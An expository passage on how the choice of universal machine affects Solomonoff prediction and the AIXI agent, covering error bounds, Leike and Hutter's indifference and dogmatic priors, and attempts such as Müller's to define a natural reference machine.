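Suppose $K(\mu)=1000$ and a decision maker who knows $\mu$ loses 1,000,000 in the long run. One who does not know $\mu$ then loses at most about 1,076,000. If changing the universal machine adds 300 bits to $K(\mu)$, this bound rises to about 1,087,000. So having to make decisions does not by itself make the choice of universal machine important.

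### When the constant is too large to help

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. On a binary sequence $s_t$ is at most 2, so the extra 208 allows completely wrong predictions on each of the first 104 symbols. The bound therefore guarantees nothing when there are only a hundred symbols to predict.

A small example shows how badly a new machine can predict in the short run. Suppose $\xi$ assigns probability 1/256 to a run of twenty 1s, and probability 0.99 to another 1 after them. Let $\rho$ be the measure that prints twenty 1s and then only 0s. The even blend $\xi'=\tfrac12\xi+\tfrac12\rho$ is again a universal mixture, and after twenty 1s it assigns probability of about 0.996 to the next symbol being 0.

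If a 1 arrives instead, $\rho$ drops out and $\xi'$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$ from then on. The total log loss of $\xi'$ is one bit higher than that of $\xi$, because it was about seven bits lower on the first twenty symbols and about eight bits higher on the twenty-first. One bit is trivial over a long sequence, but the larger loss on the twenty-first symbol matters if a lot depends on predicting that symbol.

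The constant can also be huge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor universal machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about deterministic sequences. If the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits, nothing guarantees fewer than $m$ mistakes in the first $m$ predictions. Hutter assumes that compilers between natural machines have a reasonable length. He accepts a constant of 100, and "maybe even $2^{30}$", but not $2^{500}$. A compiler of $2^{30}$ bits would add about 744 million to the error bound.

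Hutter's paper also suggests a partial remedy for short data. People rarely meet a short sequence without any background, so he proposes recording all earlier experience as data and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. A predictor that has already processed a long record may have made many of its machine-dependent mistakes before the short sequence begins, but this helps only if the record is relevant to the new problem.

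No one can compute $\xi$ exactly, and approximation makes the constant much more expensive. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose expected log loss, on sequences drawn from $\xi$, is at most $\eta$ bits above that of $\xi$ itself. They show that its total expected squared error in an environment $\mu$ is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

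The first term grows in proportion to the complexity of $\mu$, and the second grows exponentially with it. If $\eta=0.001$ and $\mu$ has complexity 20, then $\eta/w_\mu$ is about 1,000. On a machine where $\mu$ has complexity 30, $\eta/w_\mu$ is about a million, given an equally close approximation to that machine's mixture. For the exact mixture, the ten extra bits add only 7 to the error bound.

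The second term reflects an error that can actually occur. Li and Teng take an opening stretch of a sequence that is very improbable under $\xi$ and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. This hardly changes the average loss under $\xi$, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always produces this opening, the predictor makes all of the coin-flip predictions. For infinitely many environments, the resulting error matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the approximation adds only an amount proportional to $\eta$. However, changing the machine changes the prior used for this average, and their error bound for a changed prior is proportional to $\log C+C\eta$ when no environment's weight grows by more than a factor $C$. For a 300-bit compiler, $C$ can be as large as $2^{300}$.

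### Individual random sequences

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as their total probability under $\mu$ is zero. Martin-Löf randomness lets us ask precisely whether these exceptions are all obviously untypical, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin. A sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm could carry out, such as the law of large numbers. Equivalently, there is a constant $b$ with $\xi(\omega_{1:n})\le b\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ for all $n$, so no simpler explanation beats $\mu$ by more than a constant factor. Because of mutual dominance, this definition does not depend on the universal machine.

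Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, found that some mixtures $\xi$ do not converge to $\mu$ on every random sequence. Earlier publications contained a mistaken proof of this convergence. Hutter and Muchnik take $\mu$ to be a fair coin and build a random sequence $\alpha$ symbol by symbol. The next symbol is 0 if $\xi$ gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the extended string, and 1 otherwise.

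They then construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ that predicts 0 with certainty wherever $\alpha$ continues with 01, which happens in a fixed fraction of places. The blend

$$\xi'=\tfrac89\,\nu+\tfrac19\,\xi$$

is a universal mixture, and at all those places it gives 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct value is 1/2. More data never cure this, because $\nu$ does well enough on $\alpha$ to keep its influence. A longer version of the work, Hutter and Muchnik (2007), *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, adds a second, non-constructive proof.

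These proofs did not rule out a universal mixture that converges on every random sequence, and Hutter still listed its existence as an open question in 2009. Such a mixture would have given a reason to prefer one universal machine to another. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence.

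The easier of their two proofs uses a semimeasure that copies $\xi$ along $\alpha$ but gives probability zero to a 1 wherever $\alpha$ has a 0. Its posterior weight never shrinks because it matches $\xi$ along $\alpha$. The probabilities that $\xi$ gives to 0 and 1 therefore sum to less than one, by at least a fixed amount, at infinitely many places. The harder proof shows that the probability of the symbol that occurs also fails to converge to 1/2.

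So this failure can't help anyone choose a machine. It also matters little in practice, because it has probability zero under $\mu$. Lattimore and Hutter report that every universal mixture converges on the 2-random sequences, which pass even the tests that can use an oracle for the halting problem. Their paper leaves open whether a dominant semimeasure that is not a mixture can converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

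Hutter and Muchnik found a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. It is not universal, because it cuts off any semimeasure once that semimeasure has lost too much probability. They could not establish how fast the predictor converges on individual sequences.

Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Both mixtures converge to $\mu$ with probability one, so such sequences have probability zero under every computable measure. The choice of machine therefore almost never has a lasting effect on a passive predictor with enough data.

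### From predictions to an agent's values

An agent's actions help to determine what it sees, but the error bound survives this change. Fix a policy $\pi$ and let it interact with the true environment $\mu$. The policy supplies the actions, so the percepts form a random sequence, and dominance still holds whatever the actions are:

$$\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})\;\ge\;w_\mu\,\mu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

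The proof needed nothing else, so the total expected squared error in predicting percepts along the history that $\pi$ produces is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. A 300-bit compiler again adds at most 208 to this bound. The policy doesn't have to be computable, so the bound applies to AIXI, whose policy is not.

To estimate its value, the agent needs predictions about its whole future, and convergence for the next percept alone would not be enough. Dominance gives the stronger result too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it for sequences as strong merging: with probability one, the mixture's probabilities for all events in the remaining future converge to the true ones, uniformly. Scale values to lie between 0 and 1. Two estimates of the value of $\pi$ can then differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event. With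 probability one,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_k)-V_\mu^\pi(h_k)\;\to\;0,$$

where $h_k$ is the history that $\pi$ has produced by the start of cycle $k$. The same holds for $\xi'$, so on this history both mixtures eventually value $\pi$ correctly.

This does not extend to actions that the agent never takes, as the earlier example of an untried action showed. The reason lies in how the evidence changes the weights. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives the odds between two environments $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ as

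$$\frac{w_{\nu_1}(h)}{w_{\nu_2}(h)}=\frac{w_{\nu_1}}{w_{\nu_2}}\cdot\frac{\nu_1(h)}{\nu_2(h)} ,$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability of the percepts in $h$ given its actions. Suppose the two environments behave identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and differ only after some action that $\pi$ never takes. On every history the agent produces, the last factor is 1. After a million cycles, the odds are still exactly those that the universal machine set at the start.

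In two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, action 0 gives reward 0.6 until the agent first takes action 1. From then on, every reward is 1 in $\nu_1$ and 0 in $\nu_2$, whatever the agent does. On $U$ the programs for $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ take 2 and 4 bits, so the odds are four to one in favor of $\nu_1$. The expected reward from taking action 1 is therefore 0.8 per cycle, and the agent takes it at once. On $U'$ the program lengths are swapped, so the expected reward is only 0.2 and the agent takes action 0 forever.

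If $\nu_1$ is the true environment, the second agent loses 0.4 in every cycle, even though it never makes a prediction error and so easily satisfies the error bound. In the sequence of twenty 1s, the next symbol refuted the bad hypothesis regardless of the prediction, but here the agent would have to take action 1 to refute it.

Predictions about actions that the agent takes only occasionally may also be poor. The bound allows thousands of poor predictions in total, which could include every prediction about an action tried fifty times. The agent's predictions for an action have to become accurate only if it keeps taking that action, and only in the situations where it takes it.

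AIXI can be more sensitive than Solomonoff's method to the choice of universal machine even when its task is prediction. Suppose each action is a guess at the next symbol, with reward 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The guesses do not affect the symbols, but AIXI also gives weight to environments in which they do, so it may avoid a guess because of what might follow. Hutter asked in 2009 whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's method does. Leike and Hutter answered that, without further assumptions about the universal machine, one cannot conclude that AIXI succeeds in every sequence prediction task. Their main evidence is the dogmatic prior, which gives high weight to environments where departing from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. They note that adding explicit exploration can reduce the problem.

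## How a universal machine can dictate the agent's actions

The choice of universal machine can affect far more than AIXI's close decisions. Leike and Hutter built a machine on which every policy is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They also showed how to build machines on which AIXI follows almost any policy the designer chooses in advance. They describe such machines as "unlucky or adversarial" choices, but the constructions are short.

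### Adding an environment to the mixture

Most of the results rest on a lemma about blending. Take a universal mixture $\xi$ with weights $w_\nu$, any lower semicomputable environment $\rho$, and two fractions $q>0$ and $q'\ge 0$ with $q+q'\le 1$. Then

$$\xi' := q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is also a universal mixture. To prove this, note that $\rho$ is already one of the environments in $\xi$. Blending changes its weight from $w_\rho$ to $q\,w_\rho+q'$. Every other weight shrinks from $w_\nu$ to $q\,w_\nu$ but stays positive, and the weights still add up to at most one. A program can approximate the new weights from below, so they form a universal prior.

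By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some universal machine has exactly this mixture. When $q=q'=\tfrac12$, one such machine reads the first bit of its program, then runs the rest as a program for $U$ if the bit is 0 and for $\rho$ if it is 1. Every program for $U$ still works with a 0 added to the front, so it is only one bit longer.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves a more general result for sequences. Any mixture of infinitely many semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights is itself a universal mixture, as long as the semimeasures include every universal mixture. Averaging over all universal machines therefore gives the mixture defined by another universal machine.

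The lemma gives the designer a lot of freedom in choosing $\rho$. Since $\xi$ is itself lower semicomputable, $\rho$ can even match $\xi$ up to some time and differ from it afterwards.

### A machine on which every policy is optimal

Suppose the actions are 0 and 1 and the agent lives for $m$ cycles. Leike and Hutter define a new machine $U'$ that uses the first $m$ bits of its program, $s_1\ldots s_m$, to scramble the agent's actions:

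$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t}) := U(p,\;a_{1:t}\oplus s_{1:t}).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that $U'$ flips action $a_k$ if $s_k=1$ and leaves it unchanged if $s_k=0$. After cycle $m$, $U'$ flips no actions. $U'$ is universal because, given $m$ zeros followed by a program $p$, it does what $U$ does with $p$.

Each scrambling string adds $m$ bits to a program, so the mixture for $U'$ is

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{s_{1:m}}2^{-m}\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}\oplus s_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{b_{1:m}}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,b_{1:m}).$$

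The second step holds because, for fixed actions $a_{1:m}$, the string $b_{1:m}=a_{1:m}\oplus s_{1:m}$ runs through all $2^m$ possibilities as $s_{1:m}$ does. The right-hand side no longer contains the agent's actions, so they don't affect the probability of any percept sequence. All policies therefore have the same value, and all are optimal. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior the indifference prior.

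The scrambling string works like the key of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines each letter with a fresh random one. $U$ receives the result of a fair coin flip whichever action the agent chooses. Experience doesn't help the agent, because earlier percepts contain no information about the next bit of the key.

In the two-cycle toy mixture, for instance, the fixed action sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 earn $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac12$. Scrambling makes every policy, including those that react to the first reward, earn the average of these values, $\tfrac12$. The best policy earns $\tfrac34$ without scrambling.

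If the agent breaks ties by Hutter's alphabetical rule, it takes the same action in every cycle, no matter what it observes. The construction also works for larger finite action sets. One numbers the actions from 0 to $n-1$ and, instead of flipping them, adds a number from the key modulo $n$.

### A machine that enforces a chosen policy

The dogmatic prior makes one policy strictly better than the alternatives, rather than leaving the agent indifferent between them. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and weight them by a discount function with a finite sum. They define the value $V(h)$ after a history $h$ as the weighted average of the rewards still to come, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A finite lifetime is the special case in which the weights are zero after cycle $m$.

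Choose any computable policy $\pi$. It may be as foolish as always taking action 0. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ for as long as the agent obeys $\pi$, and pays nothing from the first disobedient action onwards:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \begin{cases}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if } a_1\ldots a_t \text{ all follow } \pi,\\[2pt] \xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k}) & \text{if } a_k \text{ is the first deviation and } e_k=\cdots=e_t=(0,0),\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

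The percept $(0,0)$ consists of the observation 0 and the reward 0. A program can check each action against $\pi$ because $\pi$ is computable, so $\nu$ is lower semicomputable and the mixing lemma applies. For a small number $\varepsilon>0$, let

$$\xi' := \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi .$$

(Leike and Hutter use the weights $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, which are in the same proportion and so produce the same agent.) They prove that after any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one for $\xi'$.

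The proof first works out how much weight $\nu$ has after $h$. While the agent obeys $\pi$, the environment $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as $\xi$ does, so $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$. Bayes' rule then gives $\nu$ the posterior weight

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is exactly what it had at the start. As with the untried action in the earlier example, no observation can lower this weight until the agent deviates, however long it lives.

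The value of a policy under a mixture is the average of its values under the parts, weighted by their posterior weights. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, both parts give the same value, so

$$V_{\xi'}^{\pi}(h)=V_\xi^{\pi}(h)>\varepsilon .$$

If the agent deviates, it gets 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Whatever it does afterwards, the value of deviating is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

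Following $\pi$ is therefore strictly better, which completes the proof.

### An agent that predicts well and acts badly

Suppose the agent again receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess at the next symbol of a sequence, which here consists only of 1s. Let $\pi$ be the policy of guessing 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. It is right a third of the time, so its value is about 0.33 if the discount function spreads its weight over many cycles. Let $\varepsilon=0.01$. As long as the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ stays at about 0.33, following $\pi$ also has a value of about 0.33 under $\xi'$, while deviating has a value of at most $0.01/1.01\approx0.0099$, so the agent never deviates. Leike and Hutter point out that this agent does worse than one that guesses at random.

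As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\xi'$ makes exactly the same predictions as $\xi$, and after a few hundred 1s the agent is nearly certain that the next symbol will be another 1. It still guesses 0 when $\pi$ calls for 0, because it gives 99% of its weight to an environment in which guessing 1 at that point would end all reward.

A deviation would be worthwhile only if some alternative had at least 101 times the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$. Here the best alternative is only three times as good. Yet if the agent deviated once and correctly guessed 1, the reward would rule out $\nu$, and from then on the agent would act as an ordinary AIXI agent with mixture $\xi$.

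Leike and Hutter list similar failures in other tasks. An agent that chooses among several slot machines can get stuck on any machine whose expected reward is above zero. In a world with a fixed set of states, an agent can get stuck forever in any loop that yields some reward.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, includes an experiment of this kind. The agent starts in a corner of a small maze in which one tile dispenses rewards. Its prior gives a high probability, though less than one, to the hypothesis that the neighbouring squares are traps. The agent loses 1 point per cycle by waiting and would lose 5 points per cycle forever if it fell into a trap. It stayed in its corner for the whole run and earned no positive reward, although the maze contained no traps. The program uses a small set of hypotheses instead of all computable environments, so the failure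 is not specific to the full universal mixture.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, proves this more generally. The original construction needs $\xi$ to be one of the environments that the agent considers, because $\nu$ copies it. The thesis instead gives each environment a modified copy, which behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives no reward after the agent deviates. The new prior moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its modified copy. Following $\pi$ doesn't help the agent tell the two apart, so the value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon$. The method therefore works for any class of environments that includes the modified copies.

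### Imitating any computable policy

The theorem requires $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$, but the designer is free to choose $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes. For every computable $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that

$$\big|V_\nu^{\pi'}-V_\nu^{\pi}\big|<\varepsilon$$

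for every policy $\pi'$ that is optimal for $\xi'$ and for every environment $\nu$, even an incomputable one. Here the values count from the first cycle.

The proof only has to control the agent's actions for a limited number of cycles, because later rewards have little effect on a policy's value. Let $\Gamma_k$ be the total discount weight of cycle $k$ and all later cycles. Two policies that act alike for the first $k$ cycles earn the same expected rewards in those cycles, so their values differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, this fraction is $0.99^k$, which falls below 0.01 at $k=459$. Controlling the agent for 459 cycles therefore determines its value to within 0.01.

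Only finitely many histories are that short, because the sets of actions and percepts are finite. After each of them, $\pi$ has a positive value under $\xi$, since some environment in the mixture will still give a reward. The designer picks a number $\varepsilon'$ below the smallest of these values and builds the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ with $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The resulting agent follows $\pi$ exactly for 459 cycles.

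If the agent's lifetime $m$ is finite, the same argument doesn't need to ignore the distant future. It shows that for every policy $\pi$ there is a universal mixture for which $\pi$ gives the only optimal action at every history it produces during the agent's life. The policy doesn't have to be computable in general, because a finite table can list everything it does in $m$ cycles. In this sense, every policy is the AIXI of some universal machine. This differs from the indifference prior, which makes all policies optimal at once, because here each policy has its own machine.

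These results rule out the stricter meanings of essential uniqueness. Two universal machines can make AIXI start with different actions, and in the heaven and hell example AIXI then gets a value above 0.99 with one machine and below 0.01 with the other.

Long-run agreement needs a separate argument, because it compares how two agents act on the same history, and the dogmatic prior does not determine how an agent acts on histories where the rule has already been broken. Rewarding deviation works better here than punishing it. Let $\lambda$ copy $\xi$ while the agent takes action 0, and give reward 1 at every step from the first action 1 onwards. A mixture with weight 99% on $\lambda$ and 1% on $\xi$ keeps those weights as long as the agent takes action 0.

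Suppose the true environment always gives a reward of 0.5, whatever the agent does, and successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One agent has a dogmatic prior in favour of action 0. Along its history, $\xi$'s estimate of the value of always taking action 0 converges to 0.5 and is never zero. The designer can therefore choose an $\varepsilon$ that always lies below this estimate, which makes the agent take action 0 forever. On the same history, the agent with $\lambda$ in its mixture values action 1 at 0.99 or more. It values action 0 at no more than about 0.75, because half of the remaining weight is on the next reward, which it has learned will be 0.5. From some cycle on, the two agents choose differently in every cycle, so the share of disagreements tends to one instead of zero.

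Changing the machine can also disable computable versions of AIXI. Hutter's AIXI*tl* searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program does not overestimate its own value, and then runs the program with the highest proved value. Leike's thesis describes a prior, named after Kurt Gödel, under which a given formal system can prove anything about the outcomes of only finitely many computations. With this prior, AIXI*tl* takes no actions.

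### How contrived the machines are

A natural reply is that nobody would use such machines. One way to test this is to measure how far they are from the original machine $U$ by the lengths of the compilers between them. Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds:

| New machine $U'$ | Extra bits to run programs for $U$ on $U'$ | Extra bits to run programs for $U'$ on $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ |
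| Dogmatic prior | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ |

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $m$, $\pi$ or $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the old programs. If a program starts with seven zeros, the machine can run the rest on $U$ as usual. After any other seven bits, it also runs the rest on $U$, but checks the agent's actions against $\pi$ and prints $(0,0)$ forever after a deviation. The unmodified part of the mixture then has weight 1/128, so deviating is worth at most about 0.0078.

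This change would hardly affect a predictor, because seven extra bits raise the bound on its total squared error by at most $7\ln2\approx4.9$. But the same seven bits can determine every action AIXI takes.

In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the policy. The description is short for a simple rule such as "always take action 0", but can be very long for an arbitrary policy. With two actions and two percepts, a complete table for a lifetime of 20 cycles has 1,048,575 entries, one for each history that can arise under the policy. A designer who wants to force a complicated policy on AIXI therefore has to put that policy into the machine.

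Seven bits are enough to make AIXI follow a policy worth more than 0.01. Forcing it to follow a policy that may earn much less requires a smaller $\varepsilon$, but not an extremely small one. Suppose $U$ has a codeword that, when followed by a number $j$ and a program $p$, makes $U$ run $p$ for $j$ cycles and then print reward 1 forever. Then for every $p$ that reproduces a history of length $j$, a program starting with this codeword also reproduces it. If the codeword takes $c$ bits and $j$ takes 32 bits, these programs always hold at least a fraction $2^{-(c+32)}$ of the posterior weight. During the first $2^{32}$ cycles, $\xi$ therefore gives $\pi$ at least that value, however badly $\pi$ has done.

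Setting $\varepsilon=2^{-(c+33)}$ is therefore enough to control AIXI completely for $2^{32}$ cycles, the lifetime Hutter had in mind. If $c$ is 300, running the old programs on the new machine takes 333 extra bits. For the same lifetime and binary actions, the indifference machine needs $2^{32}$ extra bits, about 4.3 billion.

Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. Their reason is clear for the indifference machine, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's whole lifetime. Compiler length doesn't rule out a dogmatic machine with a simple policy, because the compilers are short in both directions. Excluding that machine would require a different criterion for what makes a machine natural. But the theorems show only that bad machines exist, not how AIXI behaves on a machine that wasn't built around a policy.

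### Where the constructions stop working

The dogmatic prior controls the agent only while the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ never earns any reward, this value tends to zero, so in an unlimited lifetime it eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$. The agent then risks little reward by deviating from $\pi$, and may do so. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes one more bit and roughly doubles the time for which the agent is guaranteed to follow $\pi$, but if $\pi$ earns nothing, no $\varepsilon$ makes that guarantee permanent.

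The prior must also include an environment in which a deviation does permanent damage. If the agent considers only environments from which it can always recover, the hostile twins are not among its hypotheses. Leike and Hutter mention one class of such environments in which a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally, provided that it looks further and further ahead over time.

A very short horizon can also remove the threat. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds in sequence prediction if it counts only the current cycle's reward. In the example with the sequence of 1s, such an agent attaches no value to the correct guesses that $\pi$ will make later. When $\pi$ calls for a 0, the agent expects almost no reward from obeying. Guessing 1 is worth about 0.0099, because $\xi$ still has about 1% of the weight, so the agent guesses 1 and is no longer bound by the threat.

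This escape depends on the task. Suppose $\pi$ always plays a slot machine that pays 1 a third of the time. Obeying $\pi$ then gives an expected reward of about 0.33 in every cycle, while $\nu$ gives no reward in the cycle in which the agent deviates. So even an agent that looks only one cycle ahead keeps playing the same machine. It would ignore the threat only if the punishment began one cycle later.

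The indifference machine has a different limitation, because it is built for a particular lifetime $m$. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds, since actions after cycle $m$ reach $U$ unscrambled and affect the rewards. The first $m$ actions still make no difference, because $U$ receives random input in those cycles whatever the agent does. The agent's prospects at the start of cycle $m+1$ therefore don't depend on its earlier actions.

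## Attempts to single out a natural universal machine

The dogmatic machine looks contrived, but nothing in the theory so far explains what is wrong with it. A definition of a natural machine would have to explain this and exclude machines with a policy or a bizarre environment built in. It could not assume which policies are sensible or which environments are likely, because the prior has to determine both.

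The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty for ordinary language in the 1950s. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue". But for someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", green is the more complicated colour, because it means grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to universal machines. On a "natural" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones, while on a "gruesome" machine it is longer, even though both machines are universal.

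In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter wrote that identifying the natural machines would remove one of the two most important criticisms of algorithmic information theory.

### Machines that simulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive a natural universal machine from the machines themselves. He starts with a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine $U_{\text{nice}}$, $s$ has probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, $U_{\text{bad}}$ runs the rest of it on $U_{\text{nice}}$. On $U_{\text{bad}}$, $s$ has probability more than one half.

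Simulating $U_{\text{nice}}$ on $U_{\text{bad}}$ takes one extra bit, but simulating $U_{\text{bad}}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$ takes the whole string $s$. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general.

To turn this into a probability, he uses a random walk. Once a machine has read the first bit of its input, it treats the remaining bits as some other machine would, so each bit leads from one machine to another. The walk follows random bits but avoids any bit that leads to a machine that is no longer universal. From $U_{\text{bad}}$ it goes straight to $U_{\text{nice}}$, but the way back takes about a million particular bits. Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a fixed share $\mu(U)$ of its time at each machine $U$, wherever it started. These shares would form a stationary distribution, which satisfies

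$$\mu(U)=\sum_{V}\mu(V)\,P_V(U),$$

where $P_V(U)$ is the probability of stepping from $V$ to $U$. (Here $\mu$ is a distribution over machines, not the true environment.) Averaging the probability of a string over all machines with these shares would then give a value that depends on no particular machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs a path on which the walk can get lost. The machine $M_1$ cuts its input into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more bits. If it finds a block that consists only of zeros, it runs everything after that block on an ordinary universal machine. Let $M_i$ be what $M_1$ has become after $i-1$ blocks, none of them all zeros. Each $M_i$ is universal, because $i$ zeros turn it into the ordinary machine. But a random block of $i$ bits is all zeros with probability only $2^{-i}$, so the walk nearly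 always moves on to $M_{i+1}$. The probability that it stays on the path forever is at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)\approx 0.289 .$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 28% chance of never returning. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, the long-run share of time it spends at each one is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller's example fixes a string $u$ and a universal machine $U$, and admits only machines that reset to $U$ whenever $u$ appears in their input. If $u$ has ten bits, the walk spends at least 1/1024 of its time at the machine to which the resets lead. But someone still has to choose $u$ and $U$. Müller's general bounds for such sets also do not rule out contrived machines. If such a set contained both $U_{\text{nice}}$ and $U_{\text{bad}}$, the bounds would only require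 the share of $U_{\text{bad}}$ to be between about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ times and 2 times that of $U_{\text{nice}}$.

Renaming outputs creates a more general obstacle. Let $\sigma$ be a computable renaming of outputs, such as swapping every 0 and 1, and let $\sigma\circ U$ be the machine that runs $U$ and renames the result. If some codeword makes $U$ simulate $V$, the same codeword makes $\sigma\circ U$ simulate $\sigma\circ V$. The renamed machines therefore simulate one another exactly as the originals do, so any set of machines with a stationary distribution has renamed versions that are equally good. Müller compares this with encoding the state of a gas as a string, where two formats for the positions and velocities differ by a renaming and neither is the correct one.

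He concludes that every attempt to eliminate machine dependence must fail. This goes beyond his theorems, because a criterion could use the meaning of the machine's outputs. In AIXI these outputs are percepts, and part of each percept is a reward. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and let $\sigma$ swap them. Apart from the effect of missing probability, AIXI on $\sigma\circ U$ then acts as a reward minimiser on $U$ would after the same history with its rewards swapped. Yet no criterion based only on simulation can distinguish $\sigma\circ U$ from $U$.

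### Short compilers and lists of good properties

A simpler proposal is to fix a reference machine $U$ and admit only machines with short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter discuss this as a way to stop anyone from giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. With a limit of 100 bits, moving from $U$ to an admitted machine changes each environment's weight by at most a factor of about $2^{100}$. This limit excludes $U_{\text{bad}}$, which needs a million-bit compiler in one direction. Any two admitted machines are at most 200 bits apart, because their compilers can be chained through $U$.

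Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Compiler lengths alone give no reason to choose a familiar programming language as the reference. Familiar languages have fairly short compilers between them, so it hardly matters which of them is chosen. But applying the same complicated renaming to all their outputs produces a second group of languages, with the same compiler lengths within the group and long compilers between it and the first.

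For AIXI, the test would be too weak even if everyone agreed on the reference machine. The reward swap takes few bits to describe, so $\sigma\circ U$ is close to $U$. The dogmatic machine for a simple policy is also close to $U$.

Hutter also suggested a more moderate approach of listing desirable properties, considering the class of machines that has each property, and showing that the classes overlap. He noted that a few results in algorithmic information theory hold only for particular machines, so some properties do distinguish between machines. Convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence was one attractive candidate, but later work showed that no universal mixture has this property.

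Other candidates face a general problem because all universal mixtures dominate one another. If a property survives changes by a bounded factor, either all of the mixtures have it or none do. A property that excludes the dogmatic machine must therefore be sensitive to a change of about seven bits, and most theorems in the field are unaffected by differences of that size. Requiring that AIXI perform well on the machine is circular, because measuring its performance over many environments requires weights for those environments, and the weights depend on a machine.

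### The smallest machine

Another approach is to choose the smallest universal machine or the simplest programming language, on the grounds that a very small machine has no room for many arbitrary instructions. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus is a well-known candidate. It encodes lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, with only three kinds of code: 00 starts a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 refers to an input. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged is written 0010.

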